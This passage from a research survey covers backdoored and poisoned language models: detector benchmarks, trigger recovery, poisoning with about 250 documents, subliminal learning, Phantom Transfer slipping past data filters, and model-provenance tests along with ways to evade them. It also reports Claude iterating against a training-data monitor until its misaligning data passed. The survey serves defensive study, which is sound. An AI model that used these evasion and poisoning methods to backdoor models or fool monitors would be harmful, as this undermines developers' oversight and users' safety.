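| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
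| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the team gave it the exact reply to look for. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real reply, and then needed another language model to judge which ones looked malicious. These rates are well below what the two methods' inventors reported, although inventors of a new method rarely tune competing methods as carefully as their own.

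The 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still pass all 13 about half the time.

A larger reason for doubt is that all 41 models have the same backdoor trigger and reply. The trigger also began the prompt in half of the fine-tuning examples, so a model that had simply learned what its data looked like would begin about half of its invented prompts with it. If 1% of the examples had been poisoned, only about five of 510 outputs would begin with the trigger, and the search for common fragments could easily miss them. Models recite poisoned examples more faithfully than clean ones, so the scanner might do better than this suggests, but the team did not report tests with less poison.

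Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leaking stage but not quite of the final stage, where someone had to decide whether to measure repetitive answers or insecure code. The team also chose different weights γ and δ for the two tasks. For the code assistant, CodeQL might detect a master password written into a login page, but an inspector who expected a different payload would need another test.

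The scanner is designed to find fixed triggers that a model learned through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example prompts paired with the desired replies. An attacker could train the model further to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would remove the fuzziness. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise their own model later, and recommends using it alongside other defences. In November 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, described backdoors that need no training, along with new detectors that caught 91.4% of them at a false positive rate of 9.7%.

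### Inputs that work but are not the trigger

A search can find an input that produces the attacker's planted reply and still miss the real trigger. In the language-model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received the harmful replies the organisers had planted and had to find the trigger for each. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries had a recall, or overlap with the real triggers, of about 0.16. Random sentences resembling the example triggers did about as well. Contestants had much less trouble finding other inputs that forced the same replies.

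Hughes and colleagues had the same problem with their ToxScreen models, even though their inspector knows the payload. They used a standard search method that gradually improves an input to find one that stops the model refusing harmful requests. The search found many such inputs, but they were ordinary jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training without any backdoor. It never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a version adapted to look for changes in how the model represents refusal.

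They also tried about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely words, one at a time. The planted trigger usually ranked high, but so did many other tokens, and in one model the real trigger ranked in the middle. Poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, which helps an inspector detect that something is wrong but makes the trigger harder to identify.

The most successful method from Hughes and colleagues measures curvature, or how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect those weights, whereas a jailbreak only weakens their effect. The method recovered 42% of the triggers, but because it scores one token at a time, it would not suit a trigger such as a writing style. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the benchmark paper, concludes that some techniques can flag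 poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues argue that no defence against a well-made backdoor is possible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. Even a model with no backdoor has many behaviours that look like responses to a trigger. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes this from a backdoor. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner don't need to know the payload, but they rely on a guess about its form, such as a fixed sentence or a sudden loss of variety in the output. The argument still seems right for payloads that fit no such guess.

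### Triggers that are meanings

The trigger may also be an idea that users can phrase in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers in 2025 because a model that developed bad behaviour without anyone planting it would more likely react to a situation, such as a lack of supervision, than to a particular string. They assumed that the inspector knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger.

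Qin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many with a readable label such as "fruit". They took ordinary prompts, searched for a small change to the activations that would make the model give the known reply, and looked up which features that change resembled.

They planted one toy backdoor in each of three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One model refused to answer whenever the prompt concerned fruit. Another reacted only when the prompt concerned both fruit and snow sports. Hua built the third without telling Qin the trigger, which was astrology combined with prophetic language. The method led to the right trigger in all three, and for the fruit model it needed only the words "I won't answer" instead of the full reply. Versions of the method that did not use the known reply failed even on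 the fruit model.

The method then failed in more realistic settings. The team fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must also avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, the search found changes that produced the warning, but none related to peanuts. The search also had trouble with an unmodified model when given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. Its simplest version found only one feature related to Mars, in one of the three layers tested and among unrelated features. Its most elaborate version found no features related to Mars.

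Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence because the toy models gave fixed replies that contained clues to the triggers. The researchers could not tell whether their tools were too fragile or realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover, and they have stopped working on the problem.

Two later approaches also avoid searching for a string. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes training a clean model to match the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, much as late TrojAI detectors trained students to imitate a suspect's outputs. The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so the largest remaining differences point to the backdoor. These differences begin to appear on prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set it off, so a search can use them to look for the trigger.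 The method requires a clean model but no knowledge of the payload. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, and reports promising results on five kinds of attack.

### How hard the researchers train their backdoors

A detector's score also depends on how its testers planted the backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on the poisoned data. Existing detectors did well on backdoors made with the usual settings but much worse on those made with lighter or heavier training, either of which an attacker can choose. The tests predate BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, but Microsoft's 41 models were all trained with the same large amount of poisoned data, so its scanner might also do worse on backdoors planted differently.

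Crude training can also leave side effects that make a backdoored model easy to notice. On a truthfulness test, some ToxScreen models scored up to 7.5 points lower, or 10 points higher, than models fine-tuned without poison. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original *Sleeper Agents* recipe for insecure code, their models wrote flawed programs 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither year. They changed the recipe before testing the scanner. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such damaged models, but reason that a detector that fails on these will also fail on better ones.

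### Backdoors planted by outsiders

Only two of Microsoft's 41 models came from outside the team, and both were on Hugging Face. The scanner detected them, but they used the same trigger and reply as the team's own models.

Public contests in 2026 provided harder cases. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* ran published scanners on its own backdoored language model. Every scanner that could handle a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The challenge's makers think these scanners look for statistical traces of learning, which the way they built the backdoor does not leave. They had an interest in the puzzle being hard, and they admit they cannot recover the trigger from the model either.

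The trading firm Jane Street set a larger test in February 2026. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, the firm used about 20,000 GPU hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Contestants received all the weights, a service for querying the models and reading their activations, and a much smaller model to practise on.

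Another contestant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, another case of a fuzzy trigger. Three people identified the backdoor in the first large model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The contestants knew from the start that every model contained a backdoor, whereas someone inspecting a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has one.

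## Poisoned data that passes inspection, 2025 to 2026

If poisoned data were kept out of training, nobody would have to search the finished model for a backdoor. The dataset tests of 2018 worked on collections of tens of thousands of pictures, often including hundreds of poisoned ones. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also publish.

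### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random.

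The payload was harmless and was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the writing had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

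The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and the largest models trained on 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

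If the other documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and 1 in 619,000 would be poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance. The mathematical guarantee for spectral signatures wouldn't help either, because with so small a share of poisoned documents, it requires the averages of the clean and poisoned groups to be about 1,900σ apart.

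A program can read all 155 million documents, however, and easily detect hundreds of random tokens in a row. The experiment shows how little poison is enough, but not that so little poison can also be well hidden. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

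### Traits passed on through number lists

A program that reads every document still needs something to look for. In 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud reported that a model can pick up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait, and called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran a typical experiment:

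1. Give a teacher model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that makes it love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on 25,800 of these lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% when the team adjusted all the model's weights.

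Backdoors can also pass from model to model in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student learned from number lists that contained no names or French, yet it answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of those with male names. This student had more information than the lists alone provide, because it copied the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. Another version used 4.5 million lists without the probabilities.

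The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, offer a reason, which is easiest to see for a single small training step. Suppose the teacher's training moves its weights in a direction t that strengthens some trait. The same weights also produce the teacher's unrelated outputs, so those change slightly as well. Let u be the direction in which the weights have to move to change one of these outputs. The output then changes in proportion to u · t. A student that copies the change moves its own weights along u, also in proportion to u · t, and the effect on its trait is proportional to:

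(u · t) × (u · t) = (u · t)²

A square is never negative, so copying the unrelated output either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect. If the student started from a different base model, its directions would differ from the teacher's, so the two factors would no longer be equal and their product could be negative.

Li and colleagues tested their theory on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The theory does not directly explain the cat experiment, where the teacher had a system prompt and its weights did not change. For such cases, Feng and colleagues cite another proposal, in which the student learns a shift in its activations that imitates the effect of the teacher's prompt.

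Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it often disappears when the system prompt changes. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. They also found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. But Feng and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights on far more data, so "artifact" seems too strong. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter, because LoRA is a very common way to fine-tune a model.

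A content filter finds nothing suspicious in a list of numbers that carries a trait, and ordinary text can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal faithfully paraphrased other texts. Student models trained on the paraphrases showed a rise in preference for dolphins of 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

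Removing suspicious words or samples failed in two other tests. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student became at least 1,000 times more likely to produce five toxic words, although its training masked everything on a standard blocklist, including those five. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student learned from a misaligned teacher, one that behaved harmfully in ways its developers would not want. Filtering out 15% to 20% of the samples did not change how misaligned the student became.

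### Filters against Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested 11 defences on a poisoned version of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers. To make it, they had a teacher model answer the instructions briefly, with a system prompt instructing it to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model flagged as hinting at it. The rest looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, the teacher answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

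Unlike the number lists, these answers worked well even when one base model wrote them and a different one was trained on them. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites.

One defence compared how often words occur in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. Another used a language model as a judge. Each had a basic version and an informed version, which had either a clean copy of the dataset for comparison or a full description of the attack. The table shows the share of examples the defences flagged.

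| Dataset | Word frequencies | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older backdoor with an odd trigger word, basic version | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that give a model a Hitler persona, informed version | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, basic version | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, informed version | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| Clean data, basic version | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The basic judge flagged clean answers more often than poisoned ones, partly because the team had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers from the poisoned data. A real attacker could filter the data in the same way.

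The poisoned data contained clues. For the United Kingdom, the informed judge removed a list of things people forget to buy for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." Americans would say "trash bags" instead of "bin liners". Feng and colleagues report that in follow-up studies, people and language models could often identify the target by reading the data. The clues are probably easier to notice across many answers than in a single one, since a clean dataset also contains some British English.

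Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better than filtering, though Draganov and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The effect varied widely. In GPT-4.1 Mini, mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, while mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed to stop the attack, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Every example was poisoned, so there were no clean examples to separate the poisoned ones from, and the representations came from a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the poisoned data.

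### Poison that needs clean data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe poisoned examples that have little or no effect until someone adds clean ones. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned number lists never did so. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German for 72% of prompts with the name and for none without it.

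The likely explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in those examples links the trait to one rather than the other, and the model tends to associate it with the task. When the training data also includes clean examples, which have the same task without the trigger or the trait, the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger instead.

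The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% without clean data to 15.7% with it. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and poisoned data they had built themselves, and they did not test pretraining.

A dataset can be poisoned without containing anything the attacker wrote. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a bias solely by choosing which genuine examples to keep from an existing dataset.

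An attacker can also practise against a screening program. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could test its attempts on the monitor and eventually succeeded. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, similar practice had also defeated Xu and colleagues' detector for finished models in 2019.

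Judging examples one by one therefore cannot certify a dataset, because an example's effect depends on the model being trained, the training method and the rest of the dataset. A number list from a teacher model with a preference for cats may strongly affect a small adapter, hardly affect a full fine-tune of the same size, and do nothing to a model with a different base. A list from the German experiment is harmless in a dataset made up entirely of such lists, but part of a backdoor in a mixed one. Filters are still worth running because they catch cruder poison.

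### Trial models, tracing and limits on sources

An inspector can test a whole dataset by training a model on it and examining that model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another language model judge the answers. For the simple version of the attack, the judge flagged the model as suspicious in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. This method worked much less well on a backdoored version, which favoured Catholicism only when the prompt hinted at Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished either version from the clean model.

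The trial also has to match the real training closely. An inspector who trained all the weights could miss a cat preference that the developer's small adapter would later pick up from the same data. The inspector would also need the same base model and the same system prompt during testing. They would need the rest of the developer's data too, because the German backdoor would not appear in a trial on the poisoned lists alone.

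If a trial model misbehaves, the inspector can try to trace the behaviour back to particular examples. Khaddaj and colleagues did something similar for small images, but it took 100,000 training runs, far too many for a large language model. Number lists allow a more targeted method. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier research found that the trait passes through the tokens where teacher and student make different predictions, and that masking those tokens during training eliminates the effect. Finding the tokens this way requires the teacher, which an inspector who has downloaded only the dataset does not have.

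Tracing is even harder when the effect depends on a combination of examples. A test that leaves out one source at a time, like Baracaldo and colleagues', could wrongly flag the honest source of the clean lists in the German experiment, because removing those lists also removes the backdoor.

Developers can avoid having to judge individual examples by limiting which sources they accept data from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it for bad traits. A developer could also refuse data written by unknown fine-tunes of its own base model. This should prevent most subliminal learning through number lists, but not Phantom Transfer, which works across base models.

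A cap on each source's share of the data might weaken Phantom Transfer, because the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The same cap would do little to stop an attacker who needs only 250 documents, and a signature on the dataset would only show who was responsible after the attack.

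Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark a particular source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but when they deleted the names from every example in the German experiment, the backdoor did not form in any of the nine settings they tried. They knew that a name was the trigger, whereas a developer would have to guess which features to remove.

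## What a finished model reveals about its parents and training, 2024 to 2026

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that a training dataset was named for only 7.1% of them. For the rest, and for any model whose author might be lying, the main evidence about the training is the model itself.

### What a history feature has to do

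Training turns several ingredients into weights:

weights = Train(starting weights, data, order of the data, settings)

An inspector wants to infer the training data from a model's weights. The model's behaviour may not be enough, because different training can produce models that behave alike.

The weights of such models may still differ. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes an experiment on pairs of small networks with identical starting weights. The two networks in a pair first learned different tasks, then both learned a third task until they gave the same outputs. A simple classifier could still tell which task a network had learned first, using combinations of weights that had no effect on its output. With combinations that did affect the output, the classifier did no better than chance once the researchers added a little noise.

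Finding a similar trace of poisoning in language models is an open problem. A useful history feature would have to meet four requirements:

1. **Relevance.** It changes when the fact of interest changes, such as whether the training data contained a backdoor.
2. **Tolerance.** It ignores harmless differences, such as another random seed or a longer training run. TrojAI's detectors often failed here, since ordinary training settings affected their accuracy.
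3. **Resistance to forgery.** An attacker cannot cheaply remove it or fake it.
4. **Access.** The inspector can measure it with what they have, which may be only the weights or the ability to send queries.

A trace's ability to survive later training can conflict with its resistance to forgery. The trace in the paired networks survived later training because it had no effect on the outputs. For the same reason, an owner who knew about it could probably overwrite it without changing the network's behaviour.

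### Testing two models for a common origin

The strongest results concern parentage. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models descend from the same random starting weights. It uses the arbitrary order of the hidden units (the neurons inside a layer), which Huster and colleagues had treated as a nuisance and removed by sorting. A fine-tuned model inherits this order from its base model, while a model trained from scratch has its own.

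The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, moving each unit's connections with it so that the outputs stay the same. Measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle T times, and count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the other model as the original was.

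The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models are unrelated:

p = (1 + count) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles and no shuffled copy as similar as the original, p is 1/100, or 0.01.

This works because the starting weights are random, so every order of the hidden units is equally likely before training. Ordinary training methods treat all the units alike, so shuffling them before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. The same training was therefore equally likely to produce any of the shuffled copies, and an unrelated model is no more likely to resemble the original than to resemble any one of them.

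A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the two units in each pair occupy the same position. A layer with five units can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated models would have a 1 in 120 chance, or 0.8%, of matching perfectly. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines results from many layers, so the p-values for related models can be too small for a computer to store in the usual format.

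Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs that included Llemma, whose makers started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on 750 billion more tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

The feature is robust to differences in training, and the guarantee on false positives holds regardless of the models' training data. But the test provides no information about that data. For example, when Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset with different seeds, the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

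The exact test is easy to evade, because shuffling a fine-tune's hidden units before publishing it destroys the evidence without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for the many language models whose hidden units each combine two signals, computed from separate sets of weights. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once using each signal, and checks whether the pairings agree.

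This version gave values near zero for the related pairs, and its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as p-values should be. It still worked after the researchers replaced any one of a fine-tune's 32 layers of this kind with a new one trained from scratch. It could also identify which layers of Llama 3.1 Meta had reused in a smaller model. However, its false positive rate is unproven, and a cleverer attacker might find a change that defeats it.

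Both versions require the weights of both models. Neither shows whether one model is the other's parent, its child, or a sibling made from the same base model.

### Testing parentage with queries alone

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for an inspector who can only send prompts. It relies on fine-tunes usually continuing a text in the same way as their parents:

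1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models that are known not to be the suspect's parents. Avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Count how often the suspect's next token agrees with each of the others.
3. Conclude that the suspect comes from the possible parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control model.

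If the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 310, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If it agrees with the parent on only 330, the gap of 20 could easily be luck.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with up to 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they detected 80% to 90% of the fine-tunes, and when they identified a parent, they were right 90% to 95% of the time. They needed only 500 prompts for similar accuracy when they chose prompts that brought out differences between models.

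Using more prompts helped the test find more fine-tunes, but also made it sensitive to weak similarities with other causes, such as overlapping training data. The choice of control models mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four controls, chosen at random, 55% of the positive results were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and under 10% were correct in a more varied collection. Two medical models can agree simply because both learned medical language, so the controls for them need to include other medical models.

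Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's true parent. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of two independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2. The test by Nikolić and colleagues therefore meets the tolerance requirement less well than the tests that use weights, although it needs much less access.

It also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only text from the suspect model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests a fingerprint of a model's internal computation against attackers who fine-tuned a model to look unlike its parent on 200 prompts. The attackers succeeded almost completely on those prompts, but the fingerprint worked much better on prompts that the tester had kept secret. For one of the two models, a stronger attack mainly damaged the model.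 Attackers can also fake a relationship between models. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) cites earlier security studies in which people removed or disguised evidence of ownership, or used it to make false accusations.

### Reconstructing family trees

Neither approach determines which of two related models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) combines two measurements to reconstruct a whole family tree. The distance between two models' weights indicates whether one came directly from the other, since each round of fine-tuning moves the weights further from where they started. For LoRA adapters, the method instead uses the rank of the weight difference, which is the number of independent directions in the change.

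The direction comes from kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. If w is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer, the layer's kurtosis is:

average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Kurtosis is 1 for a layer with five weights of −1 and five of 1, and 5 for a layer with eight weights of 0, one of −1 and one of 1. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises almost steadily while a model learns from broad data and falls while the model specialises. Of two related specialised models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the family tree that keeps the total distance between linked models small and has few links that contradict the direction suggested by kurtosis.

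The tests used collections of 105 image models, each containing five families with the same architecture. The method recovered every parent-child link when the models were LoRA adapters of varying rank, 96% when the ranks were the same, and 94% for full fine-tunes. For a mixture of LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes, which is closest to a real website, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method made one mistake, listing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of as its sibling.

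The inspector has to know whether each model was learning broadly or specialising, because the wrong assumption swaps parent and child. Models made by merging several parents do not fit into a tree, although an early experiment suggests that the weights can reveal both parents. Forging the evidence would probably be easy, since shuffling the hidden units would spoil a position-by-position comparison and adding a few extreme weights would raise a model's kurtosis.

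### Traces of the training order

Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, which relies on models predicting recently seen text better, needed checkpoints from the training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, need only the finished model and a record of the order in which its supposed parent saw the training data. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has reused, on which traces of the older writing remain.)

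Let xᵢ be a passage from the parent's training data and tᵢ its place in the order. The tester computes:

score = correlation between log [P(xᵢ) / P₀(xᵢ)] and tᵢ

P is the probability that the suspect model gives to the passage, and P₀ is the probability that an unrelated model gives to it, which corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. The correlation compares ranks, so it is positive if later passages tend to score higher.

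Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not do systematically better on passages that came late in training. This makes the p-value exact, whatever the data contains. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make them convincing. A correlation of 0.02 could easily arise by chance over 1,000 passages, but the probability of one that high is less than one in a billion over 100,000.

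Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting their base model's training text, so further training that hides the trace may also badly damage the model. An OLMo model still carried a detectable trace of its first pass through the data after training on 2.3 trillion more tokens.

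The method also exposed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works. According to the documentation, the model's makers removed duplicate documents from its training data, but the test strongly suggests that they trained it on the version with the duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

This result comes closer than any parentage test to checking what data a model learned from, but it was possible only because both versions of the data, and their order, were public. Most developers keep that information private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. But publishing the order might help a forger, who could produce the correlation by training an unrelated model on the same passages in the same order.

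Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for signs of training order in a model's activations instead. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 1 billion weights in six stages, each with facts about different famous people under invented names. They then asked the model about each name and averaged the activations for each stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of the stages.

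A probe could distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. When the researchers repeated an earlier stage at the end, that stage's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Thirty more passes through all the data, mixed together, reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

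The researchers trained the probes on names whose stage they already knew. An inspector with a downloaded model has no such labels, so can't train probes this way to find behaviour that someone added late. The line's direction was similar in four separate training runs, so an inspector might be able to use the direction from another model, but that would need testing.

The signal also fails the tolerance requirement, because training longer on a stage made that stage look more recent. An attacker could exploit this by training again on older material after planting a backdoor. Krasheninnikov and colleagues were only about 60% accurate at identifying the stage in which the model had seen a particular question, rather than a particular name.

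### Traces of the subject matter

Some methods can find out what a fine-tune was about without a list of possible datasets. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tune with its base model on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts, and record their activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
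2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tune's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the activations represent.
4. Add a larger version of the difference to the fine-tune's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see what it writes about.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Its average difference translated into words that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee. The preference was easy to detect in the finished model, though not in its training data.

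The team gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what each fine-tune was for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of 91% of the 33 fine-tunes. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by keeping a constant slight bias toward baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training data, but two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

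Variety in the training data weakens the trace. The team trained models on 40,000 documents containing invented facts, mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding even a tenth as much ordinary text made the trace much weaker. When the two amounts were equal, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

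Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data hides less from newer methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the output probabilities of the base and fine-tuned models. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also uses only output probabilities. It recovered specific invented facts and a fictional character that the language model used to write the training data had repeatedly inserted. Both methods need less access than comparing activations, but they still require the base model.

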